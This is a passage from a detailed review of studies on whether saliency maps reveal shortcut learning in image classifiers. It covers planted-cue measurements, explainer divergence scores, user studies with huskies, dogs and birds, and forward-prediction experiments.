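An engineer who receives a single model can't make the comparison anyway, because she has no second map to compare with the speckles she sees on a hand X-ray. If she had a network she knew was free of the shortcut, she could use that network instead. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes an audit for people who can train additional models. It divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by average importance over a whole dataset, and compares the rankings of three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute. Averaging over a dataset should remove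 much of the variation between individual maps. But the audit needs training images labeled with the attribute, so somebody must already suspect that the attribute matters.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticized the similarity measures themselves in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They made artificial maps for a simple task in which a stripe was the shortcut. One set was ideal, with all the importance on the stripe whenever the shortcut model used it, and the other was random noise. The measures barely distinguished the two sets. For known-cue detection, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. For cause for concern, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996.

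This is puzzling at first, because Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM below 0.00023 between two random images. The formula suggests a reason. For two small windows $x$ and $y$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x \mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average value in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero, and they depend on the range of values that the user assumes. Two windows of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. If they also have the same average and the same variance $v$, the formula reduces to

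$$\frac{C_2}{2v + C_2}$$

This is 0.005 if $v$ is a hundred times $C_2$, and 0.98 if $v$ is a hundredth of $C_2$. The same noise can therefore score near 0 or near 1, depending on how the researchers scale it. Differences in scaling probably explain the two teams' opposite results. Because scaling matters this much, the figures from Ye and Farnia are only a rough guide to what normal hand X-ray models would have scored.

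Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measure with a test of whether a program can tell which maps come from shortcut models. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models from different starting weights. The program learned from the maps of 70 models of each kind and was then tested on the remaining 60 models, using images it had not seen. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% means that the maps contain nothing the program can use. The measure worked as intended on the artificial maps, with the ideal maps scoring 82% and the noise scoring 51%.

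The researchers then tested Integrated Gradients on two sets of computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid shapes in a room). The planted cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. The table gives the program's accuracy.

| Images and cue | Shortcut class, with the cue | Shortcut class, clean | Other classes, clean |
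|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 90% | 84% | 59% |
| dSprites, stripe | 96% | 90% | 69% |
| dSprites, noise | 87% | 86% | 61% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 99% | 100% | 98% |

The most important result is that the program recognized shortcut models from maps of clean images, which lack the cue. It hardly ever made a mistake on 3dshapes. Because it had not processed these networks before, the difference between shortcut and normal models must be larger, or at least more consistent, than the variation among normal models. For simple images, this answers the question that the 2022 experiment left open.

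But the result is of little use to an engineer with only one model, because the program needed 140 models with known answers, all trained with or without the cue it was looking for. The paper describes detecting unknown shortcuts, but the cue was unknown only in the sense that some of the images did not contain it. The program also reports only whether a model learned the shortcut, without showing where the cue is in the image. Cardozo and colleagues say that the 3dshapes maps for clean images of other classes show no humanly recognizable sign of the shortcut. By this account, the maps contain information about the shortcut that people can't see.

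### Forcing a network to use the cue

The ideal map of Adebayo and colleagues gives all the importance to the tag, which assumes that the network uses nothing else. But a network with a high spurious score may also use the bones of the hand, and then a faithful map should highlight both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* against an earlier experiment by some of Adebayo's team, in which the background predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that a network could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so the correct map would not necessarily highlight only the background.

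They solved this problem by making the birds useless for predicting the labels. They collected photographs of pairs of similar bird species and kept each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. A network that uses only the bird then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% for $r = 0.5$. They then added a cue to every picture that now had one of the two labels. When $r = 0.5$, any network with an accuracy well above 50% must be using the cue.

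The researchers planted five cues: blur around the edge of the picture, a darker center, a color shift in a vertical stripe, random pixels in a stripe, and a small text watermark. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For each of these 70, they calculated the share of total importance in the region where the cue could appear. This share should have been close to 100%.

None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. The best, a gradient-based version of SHAP, averaged 69% in regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a map of random dots would have scored 40%. Results also varied a lot with the cue, so a method that worked for a watermark might fail for a color shift.

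Saliency maps can also have trouble locating a small, distinct patch. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested classifiers that receive both an image and a text, after planting a marker on handwritten digits and a hospital token on chest X-rays. It measured overlap as the area shared by the highlighted region and the patch, divided by the total area that either covers. The paper's own method, which edits the input and measures how the prediction changes, reached 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays. The best of the input-level methods it compared reached 0.56 and 0.15. A map that highlights the token can still have a low overlap if it also highlights much of the surrounding chest. But a person looking for an unknown cue can easily overlook a token inside a large highlighted area.

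These experiments and a few others suggest that a map is likely to miss a shortcut when the cue is absent from the images someone inspects, is rare, is spread over the image, or overlaps the object.

### The cue is absent from the inspected images

When an X-ray has no hospital tag, a saliency map can at most highlight the place where the tag would have been. Zhou and colleagues argue that this can be correct, because if every picture of one class has a watermark at the top, a network may treat an empty top edge as evidence for the other class. They therefore counted importance in the cue's region as correct even on pictures without the cue. The maps still revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They suggest that the network detects the watermark and otherwise gives a default answer, so no particular pixels represent the absence. Methods that hide parts of the picture,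 such as LIME, have the further problem that they can't add a missing watermark to test its effect.

Birchfield's white-square network is an exception, because its Grad-CAM maps usually peaked in the corner even on clean pictures. For a second network that had never learned the shortcut, neither Grad-CAM nor gradient maps ever peaked there, even on pictures with the square. Birchfield reports no figure for this second network on clean pictures. He attributes Grad-CAM's success to the way it averages gradients over a whole feature map, which removes pixel-level noise.

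It helped that the marker was always in the same corner, because the network could learn to check that corner and a saliency map could highlight it even when it was empty. A watermark that moves from picture to picture has no fixed location to highlight. A person would also have to work out what a highlighted patch of empty sky or road meant.

### The cue is rare

If a share $p$ of the pictures contains the cue, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen pictures include none of them is

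$$(1 - p)^n$$

About 20% of the PASCAL VOC horse pictures had the copyright tag, so someone who opened ten of them at random would miss it about 11% of the time. If a cue were on only 1% of the pictures, they would miss it 90% of the time. They would need to open 299 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing the cue even once, and one example may not be enough to raise suspicion.

A network can learn a cue that most of its training pictures lack. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras and placed a watermark with varying text in a random corner of some zebra pictures. They computed LRP maps for test pictures that all had a watermark. They then used a segmentation program to outline named parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and ranked the parts by average importance instead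 of viewing the maps one by one.

The watermark stood out in this ranking once about 15% of the zebra pictures had one, before it had a clear effect on accuracy. Up to about 25%, the networks were almost equally accurate on test pictures with and without watermarks. At the highest percentage, the difference grew to 50 percentage points, because the network called every picture with a watermark a zebra and every other picture a horse. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that traces predictions back to pixels in the training pictures. This method likewise highlighted a planted patch more strongly as the patch became more common.

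So maps can contain evidence of a fairly rare shortcut before it visibly lowers accuracy. But the test was easier than real use in two ways. Every test picture had the watermark, whereas someone who opened ten random zebra pictures from the training set at the 15% level would have a 20% chance of seeing no watermark. Hinns and Martens also included "watermark" in the list of twelve parts for the program to outline. A cue that nobody thinks to list won't appear in the ranking unless the program chooses the parts itself.

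### The cue is spread over the image

When a shortcut is a blur, a tint or faint noise across the whole picture, a saliency map has no specific region to highlight. Each pixel contributes a little, and the map looks like the static that gradient maps show for any picture. Zhou and colleagues used cues that covered only part of the picture, so a correct map was at least possible. They varied how visible each cue was, for example by changing the strength of the blur or the font size of the watermark, while keeping its region the same. SHAP gave a watermark more importance as the text got larger. The other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend, and no method found the less visible cues reliably. People need the most help with these cues, since they can see a large watermark without a map.

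Methods that divide the picture into segments also need those segments to match the cue. Adebayo and colleagues ran several segmentation algorithms on their altered images. The algorithms isolated the tag as its own segment in only 25% of the examples, and they were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. When a cue isn't isolated, LIME, which scores segments, would assign the cue's importance to the larger segment that contains it.

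People may still detect a large cue from a saliency map if they can name the cue. Hinns and Martens also trained a network on photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing, in which the surroundings predicted the activity. Their ranking gave high importance to image parts such as rock and water, and generally gave them less importance for a second network trained on more varied photographs. A highlighted rock face gives viewers a possible explanation, but a highlighted blur does not.

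### The cue overlaps the object

The darker center that Zhou and colleagues planted often falls on the bird. A perfect map would therefore color the middle of the picture whether the network relies on the darker center or recognizes birds by their plumage. The viewer sees color where she hoped to see it and has no reason to look further. The map is faithful but doesn't reveal the shortcut, because it assigns one number to each pixel and can't separate the bird's shape from its brightness. It would even pass numerical tests like the one above, since all the importance falls inside the cue's region.

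The division of credit between object and cue is also unreliable when they lie in different places. Zhou and colleagues tested this by keeping more of the original labels, so that the bird became useful again. Suppose the bird alone allows 80% accuracy and the cue allows 100%. If the cue comes first, it raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. If it comes after the bird, it adds 20. The Shapley value, the rule from game theory on which SHAP is based, averages the two gains to 35 points out of a total of 50, so the cue should get 70% of the importance. In general, for a network with perfect accuracy, its share should be at least

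$$1.5 - r$$

SHAP's share for the watermark fell as $r$ rose. The gradient followed the expected range only for the class that had the watermark. No method, including SHAP, showed this pattern for the other four cues. A map that puts half its color on the bird and half on a stripe of shifted hues is therefore poor evidence of how much the network depends on either.

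## Do people notice a shortcut they were not told about?

In the planted-cue experiments, programs compared maps with other maps. People might do worse than a program because they look at only a few pictures, or better because they know that a watermark has nothing to do with horses. Several teams have given people maps and asked them to judge the model. The results depend heavily on how much the instructions or the model's visible mistakes revealed about the shortcut.

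### Huskies, wolves and snow

The most encouraging result comes from the paper that introduced LIME, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, and "husky" otherwise.

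The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students were then asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next they saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and the majority decided whether a student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

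After the 27 students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named the snow as a cue rose from 12 to 25. So at least 13 students noticed the cue between the two rounds. Those who had named it earlier had also offered other guesses, and the group was much more certain afterward.

We can't tell from this before-and-after design how much of the change came from the explanations. The students had a second look at the same pictures, and hearing the same questions again may have suggested to them that their first answers were wrong. Measuring this effect would have required a group that saw the pictures twice without explanations, and the study had none. A second look alone is unlikely to have changed 13 people's answers, but the true effect of LIME could be much smaller than the change in these counts.

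The students also never rated a good classifier, so the study measured how often they caught a bad one but not how often they would have rejected a good one. This matters because explanations might lower trust in any model, for instance if patches of a photograph look like an odd basis for a decision.

The classifier's mistakes also revealed that it relied on snow. Both wrong answers fit the rule "snow means wolf", and 12 students worked that out without any explanation. Mistakes would not reveal a horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag in this way if every tagged picture in the test set showed a horse. Snow is also easy to name and covers much of the picture.

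The same paper reports an experiment with two text classifiers. One was the original classifier of messages about Christianity and atheism, and the other was a cleaned version, trained without many of the misleading words. Crowd workers saw explanations from both and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. The original had higher held-out accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) but did worse on websites about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). With 100 workers per condition, people were good at choosing the cleaned version. They had two advantages over someone with a saliency map, since they could compare two models and could read the cue as a word in the explanation.

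### Image or caption?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked an easier question. They added captions to the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the data, the caption always named the object. In others, a random word replaced the correct one with a set probability, up to 100%. They trained a network on each version, then tested it on pictures without captions. A network that did badly on this test had relied on the caption rather than the image.

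Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged the networks trained with 0% and 100% random captions. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of three objects and two saliency methods (Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the image and the caption each were to the network, and rated their own confidence.

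The workers correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Fifty workers did six tasks each, and with only 300 judgments, chance could easily produce a two-point difference. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either rated the image and caption about equally or rated the wrong one higher. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

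For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the image. But workers who judged the network trained with correct captions thought the caption mattered more than the image, and those who judged the other network saw no difference between the two. The maps may have highlighted the letters because of their sharp edges, as seems to have happened with the watermark in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. Whenever one of the two methods led workers to the right answer, the other did not.

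The rating form named the caption as a possible cue, so the study did not test whether people notice an unknown one. This makes the result worse for saliency maps, because the workers only had to choose between two named parts of the picture and the maps did not help them do it. However, the workers were not specialists and saw four pictures at a time, and the study used a single network for each level of noise.

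### Rating defective dog classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked people to judge the model itself. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs of four breeds at a time, with the model's answer and a saliency map for each, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also chose a reason for their rating from a list or wrote their own.

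The researchers prepared five conditions: a normal model, a model trained on random labels, a model whose last layer had lost its trained weights, a normal model given breeds it had never learned, and a shortcut model. The shortcut model was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, with beagles in a canyon, Chihuahuas against blue sky, and Great Pyrenees in snow. The researchers asked participants for a general judgment of the model and did not point them to the backgrounds.

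Participants firmly rejected the three models with other defects, mostly because those models predicted the wrong breeds; the maps had little influence. The shortcut model is more interesting because it can predict the right breed as long as the dog has the usual background. The table gives the median rating, with the mean in brackets.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
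| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Shortcut | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people were uncertain and did not convincingly reject the shortcut model, since the ratings varied widely and some participants still recommended it. This conclusion is rather harsh for gradient and SmoothGrad maps, where the shortcut model's average rating was on the negative side of the scale and at least 1.5 points lower than the normal model's. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the shortcut model slightly higher than the normal one.

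The participants' reasons help explain the difference. With every method, most participants who judged the shortcut model said the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. So people shown Integrated Gradients maps also noticed something odd, but they did not rate the shortcut model lower than the normal one. They rated the normal model low too, which suggests that its maps also looked odd to them.

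The good results don't prove that the maps made people suspicious, because no group rated the models without maps, and a beagle pasted into a canyon might arouse suspicion by itself. Participants could also choose the listed reason without identifying the cue, if they saw color scattered away from the dog but didn't realize that the model recognized canyons.

The researchers add that people may have relied on the breed names because they know dogs. People who can't tell whether an answer is right, such as many engineers looking at an X-ray, would have to rely on something else.

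### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues also report a larger experiment in their 2022 paper with the planted-cue measures, adding one group that saw no explanations and another that received a warning. They asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers for deployment on the same five-point scale and to give a reason. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people unfamiliar with the field.

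The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. They told one group explicitly about potential spurious cues and told the other, the blinded group, nothing. The study compared four kinds of evidence:

- SmoothGrad maps.
- Concept scores from TCAV, the method that Kim and colleagues introduced alongside their caption study. A person names a concept and supplies example pictures, and the method measures how sensitive the score for a class is to it.
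- Influential training images, the ones that would most change the model's error on the current picture if they were left out of training.
- The model's predictions alone, as a control.

The table gives the median recommendations.

| Evidence | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
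| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If an explanation works, people who see it should be less willing to recommend a shortcut model. Unwarned participants with SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, the neutral midpoint of the scale, so at least half rated it 3 or higher. The same holds for the other two kinds of explanation, and the researchers therefore conclude that unwarned users did not reject the shortcut model with any method. The only median below 3 was a 2, from warned participants with concept scores.

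Unwarned participants in the control group, who saw no explanations, gave the shortcut model a 4. Ratings were one point lower with each kind of explanation, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. Influential training images seem to have made people more cautious in general, because the normal model also got a 3. With SmoothGrad maps, the normal model kept its 4, so the maps may have raised some justified doubt about the shortcut model. That could be enough for an engineer who would follow up a doubt with an intervention test, but not for one who approves every model she doesn't reject.

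A one-point difference in medians is weak evidence, though. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the shortcut model higher than the normal model (4 versus 3), when they should have rated it lower. If a difference of this size can appear when people have no useful evidence, the drop from 4 to 3 needs replication.

The warning made surprisingly little difference for people with maps. It should have made the unknown cue known to them, yet their median rating for the shortcut model stayed at 3, and the paper does not mark this result as significant. Not knowing about the cue therefore can't fully explain their ratings. Perhaps they could not find the cue among the speckles of a SmoothGrad map, or they found it and did not think it serious. The ratings don't show which. With concept scores, a warned participant can look for the suspected cue by name.

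The paper also doesn't report which of its three planted cues the participants saw. This matters because, in its measurements, the maps matched a tag far better than a blurred background. If participants judged a model that relied on a tag, the result counts against saliency maps in general. If the model relied on a blur, the result mostly confirms that maps are poor at showing blurs.

### How practitioners search

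Engineers normally choose which pictures to open, form a guess and check it, rather than rating a model from a fixed set of pictures. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 practitioners do this in one-hour sessions. All had experience with machine learning, but six had developed at most one image model. The researchers told them that an intern had left behind a classifier for ten species of birds, and asked whether the company could deploy it or what needed improvement.

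The researchers had planted several defects. Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did. Some test pictures of the woodpecker had no cactus, so this shortcut caused visible errors. The classifier also used water to recognize hooded mergansers, a kind of duck. The training and test pictures of mergansers were similar, so this shortcut caused no errors.

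The practitioners had saliency maps, a list of named features that the model used for each species, and a confusion matrix, which shows how often the model classifies each species as each of the others. Most started from a cell with many errors. The program then showed pictures of the two species side by side, including both correctly and incorrectly classified ones. The practitioners compared the maps, guessed at a cause, and checked the guess by opening more maps or looking for the feature in the list. Others started from a surprising feature in the list and then looked at a few individual maps.

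Participants found an average of 3.5 defects along with a suitable remedy, and the most successful found seven. These numbers do not measure unaided discovery, because the researchers let people explore freely and then discussed four specific failures with them. The researchers also left three experienced participants out of the plotted results because these three did not want to search for defects by examining the model's features. The study had no comparison group that worked without explanations.

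The result is much less encouraging for shortcuts like the merganser's water, because participants did not consider that a correct answer could rely on a shortcut unless the researchers nudged them. Some found one by chance when they opened correctly classified pictures for comparison and saw a map that highlighted something irrelevant. Others noticed "water" or "branch" in the list of features. Very few people would expect a bird classifier to need a branch, and reading the word makes the problem obvious faster than seeing a patch of color does.

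Balayn and colleagues also describe how people misread the maps. Some assumed that whatever the map highlighted was a relevant feature if the picture was classified correctly and an irrelevant one if it was misclassified. This assumption hides shortcuts, because shortcuts usually lead to correct answers. People reconsidered when they were warned about it. Others formed a guess from very few pictures, never checked it, and proposed a remedy for the wrong problem.

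The researchers attribute one participant's decision to stop searching early to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. After a few pictures, the participant decided that the model relied too much on color. The participant then opened pictures of other species, found color there too, and took this as confirmation, without checking which colors caused errors for which birds or looking for other defects. The guess was so general that almost any map of a colorful bird would support it, though it was not exactly wrong. The example shows that confirmation bias can end a search early, but one participant is too few to tell how often it does.

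### Why engineers look mainly at errors

People can also stop searching early because looking at maps is tedious. In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five industry practitioners with three to eight years of machine learning experience. All five considered the maps valuable and had found some that highlighted something unreasonable. But one said that, although he would like to check the map for every picture, he ends up checking only the misclassified ones, or even fewer. Another, whose model has over 4,000 classes, can consider only a few major classes.

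They were also unsure how to interpret the strange maps they found, and several relied on gut feeling. One compared judging a model by example maps to cherry-picking, since nobody can tell whether the examples reflect a pattern or just noise. Another wanted a measure of how much a suspicious case matters across the whole dataset.

Checking only the errors saves time, but it can make a shortcut harder to find than opening pictures at random. Suppose a test set has 100 horse pictures, 20 of them with a copyright tag. A classifier that relies on the tag recognizes 19 of the 20 tagged horses and 56 of the 80 others. Of the 25 pictures it gets wrong, only one has the tag. An engineer who opens ten of those 25 at random has a 40% chance of seeing a tag, compared with about 90% if she opens ten of the full 100 at random. In the husky experiment, by contrast, the two errors were strong clues that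 the classifier relied on snow.

Sun and colleagues built a program, DeepFuse, to reduce this work. It detects 80 types of everyday objects and lists those in the highlighted areas, for both correct and incorrect predictions. The user marks which objects are relevant to the task, and the program sorts the pictures into reasonable and unreasonable. The user can then correct the highlighted areas, and the program retrains the model to match. In a two-day study, 12 experienced engineers used it to revise a classifier that labels people by gender. All 12 produced a more accurate model with more reasonable maps than existing techniques did.

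The program directed the engineers to objects outside the person, so they knew what kind of problem to look for. This therefore doesn't show that they could find an unknown cue. The program's list can include only 80 types of object, such as neckties and bicycles, so a hospital tag or a blurred background can't appear in it.

### Related studies since 2024

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps sometimes help, but null results and even harm are quite common. Benefits were more frequent in tasks about the model, such as detecting its biases, than in tasks about the picture. Müller cites the caption study and the bird study as evidence that people misinterpret which features matter.

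In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students reviewed concepts that a model uses and marked the spurious ones, in six sessions with four tasks each. This tests whether people can judge a cue once a program has presented it to them. It doesn't test whether they would notice a shortcut without being warned, because the students were asked to look for spurious concepts. They also did not have to find the cue in a saliency map.

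*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) examined whether first impressions affect how people check explanations. Its two experiments had 713 participants in total. Each person saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could choose when the boxes were wrong. In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes each person saw were right overall. The share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

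People's corrections were generally good, and the order in which they saw correct and incorrect boxes had only small and inconsistent effects on quality, so there was little sign that seeing mostly correct boxes first made people careless about later errors. Order had a small effect on how much people agreed with the classifier within a session, and none on how accurate or trustworthy they said it was. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to this kind of work. However, their participants knew that a correct box had to enclose the face. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such standard to check against, so an early impression may influence them more.

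## Do saliency maps help people predict a model's behavior?

Forward prediction tests what people learned about a model more directly than deployment ratings, which don't show whether a person found the shortcut. Participants study the labels a model gives to some example images, with or without saliency maps, and then guess its labels for new images. A guess is correct if it matches the model's label, even when the model is wrong. Someone who has worked out that a classifier labels any animal on snow a wolf should therefore guess "wolf" for a husky on snow.

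In one experiment, saliency maps greatly helped people predict the behavior of a biased classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. With ordinary classifiers, the maps have mostly helped a little, made no difference or made people's predictions less accurate.

### Why the map should be hidden during the test

In some experiments, people see a saliency map for each new image while they guess the model's answer, and the map can reveal that answer. For example, if a method colored the whole picture red whenever the model answered "wolf" and blue whenever it answered "husky", people would soon guess perfectly without learning how the model tells the animals apart. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, and they show maps only with the examples participants learn from. To predict well, participants have to infer a rule from those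 examples and apply it to a new picture.

Prior knowledge can also inflate the score. A good classifier is usually right, so a person who can name the animal will predict most of the classifier's answers without learning anything about how it behaves. Colin and colleagues dealt with this by choosing pictures so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Someone who only names the animal then scores 50%. Language models that stand in for human participants may have the same problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that concept explanations made only a limited difference to the language models' predictions when the class names were visible, and examines the hypothesis that the language models mostly solved the classification task from what they already knew.

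### Three tasks with fifteen examples each

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analyzed the answers of the 723 who passed their screening. The screening included a practice task that tested whether people could use saliency maps to work out a simple rule, so the results describe people who could already do this in an easy case.

Each participant worked on one classifier in three short sessions. In each session, they studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, with the five examples still available. One group saw no maps. Six groups each saw maps from one attribution method next to the examples. An eighth group, the control, saw maps unrelated to the classifier, made by a model of human attention to highlight the parts of a picture that people tend to notice. This group would also improve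 if any colorful overlay made people study the examples more carefully.

The researchers measure a method's usefulness with a ratio. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for a new picture $x$, $h_K(x)$ the guess of a person who has studied $K$ examples with maps, and $h_0(x)$ the guess of a person who has studied the same examples without maps. Then

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(h_K(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(h_0(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

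By the last session of the husky and wolf task, participants had studied 15 examples. Those with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers and those without maps 62.9%, so Utility-15 is 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios across the three sessions, which is close to their average.

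The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last session, with the overall Utility score in brackets.

| Maps shown with the examples | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control, unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 (0.95) | 80.2 (1.02) | 48.5 (0.94) |
| Gradient | 73.3 (1.06) | 82.4 (1.13) | 58.2 (1.00) |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 (1.06) | 79.5 (1.05) | 62.6 (0.95) |
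| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 (1.15) | 85.3 (1.11) | 58.3 (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 (1.20) | 86.3 (1.13) | 61.4 (0.93) |
| Occlusion | 78.1 (1.22) | 82.9 (1.10) | 55.1 (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 (1.34) | 82.4 (1.10) | 54.1 (0.90) |

Each group had about 30 people, so each percentage rests on roughly 210 guesses, and differences of a few points mean little.

The first task repeats Ribeiro and colleagues' scenario, in which a classifier relies on snow or grass in the background. People predicted the classifier's behavior significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no maps. Control maps did not help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier and not just from extra attention to the pictures. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is thin. People shown control maps were only 1.5 points behind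 those shown no maps in the last session of this task, and slightly ahead in the leaf task.

By a rough calculation, about 68% of the participants with Grad-CAM may have discovered that the classifier follows the background, compared with about 26% of those without maps. The calculation starts from the Grad-CAM group's accuracy of 84.1% and assumes that the classifier always follows the background, that everyone who discovers this uses it, and that everyone else goes by the animal and scores 50%. Real participants surely didn't divide so neatly, but a group can hardly reach 84% on these pictures without using the background in some way.

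In the second task, a classifier distinguished leaves from two plant families. The researchers picked families that differ in fine details such as veins and edges instead of overall shape, so that lay people would not see the answer immediately. Every method scored above 1, and the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no maps. Utility scores from different tasks are not directly comparable, because they depend partly on how well people do without maps. People did well on leaves without help, which is part of the reason these scores look modest next to Grad-CAM's 1.34. A group that predicted every answer correctly in the last session would have had a ratio of only 100 / 78.6 = 1.27 on leaves, against 100 / 62.9 = 1.59 on huskies and wolves.

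The third task used a standard ImageNet-trained network and two species it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. None of the six methods helped significantly, and no overall score was above 1.

### Where the model looks and what it uses there

Differences in faithfulness, or how well a map shows what the network used, do not seem to explain the fox result. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with Deletion, a common test that removes the pixels a map rates highest and records how far the classifier's score falls. By this measure, the maps for foxes were not noticeably less faithful than the others. Across the methods, faithfulness was at most weakly related to usefulness, and the relation may even have been negative, since some of the methods that helped people least had some of the best faithfulness scores. Two other faithfulness measures predicted usefulness no better.

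Faithfulness may still matter, because the six methods also produce maps that look very different, and a faithful map may have failed because it was hard to read. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the explanations' appearance the same and varied only their accuracy. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. A highlighted stretch of each graph overlapped the part that actually determined the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Large errors in a map therefore seem to make people's predictions worse, but the smaller differences that researchers often compete over may not matter to users.

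Colin and colleagues next considered whether some maps were too complicated. They measured complexity by how well a map compresses as a JPEG file. The simplest maps were the most useful for huskies and wolves, but the pattern was unclear for leaves, and the fox maps were no more complex than the rest.

Their preferred explanation is that a map shows where a classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If a map highlights snow under a wolf and grass under a husky, the difference is obvious. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still has to work out whether the network responds to their length, shape or fur color. To test this, the researchers cut out the most highlighted patches for each class and compared them using a program that approximates human judgments of similarity. For Grad-CAM, similarity between the classes was 0.24 for huskies and wolves, 0.31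 for leaves and 0.38 for foxes. Across all tasks and methods, the maps were less useful when the patches were more similar.

This account is plausible, but one of their results doesn't fit it well. Integrated Gradients significantly helped people with leaves, even though its similarity was higher on leaves (0.41) than on foxes (0.39). The comparison also covers only three tasks, which differ in other ways. The husky classifier follows one rule that a person can put into words, while the fox network may have made its mistakes for many reasons. If so, fifteen examples would not have been enough even with perfect maps.

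### Small, null and negative results

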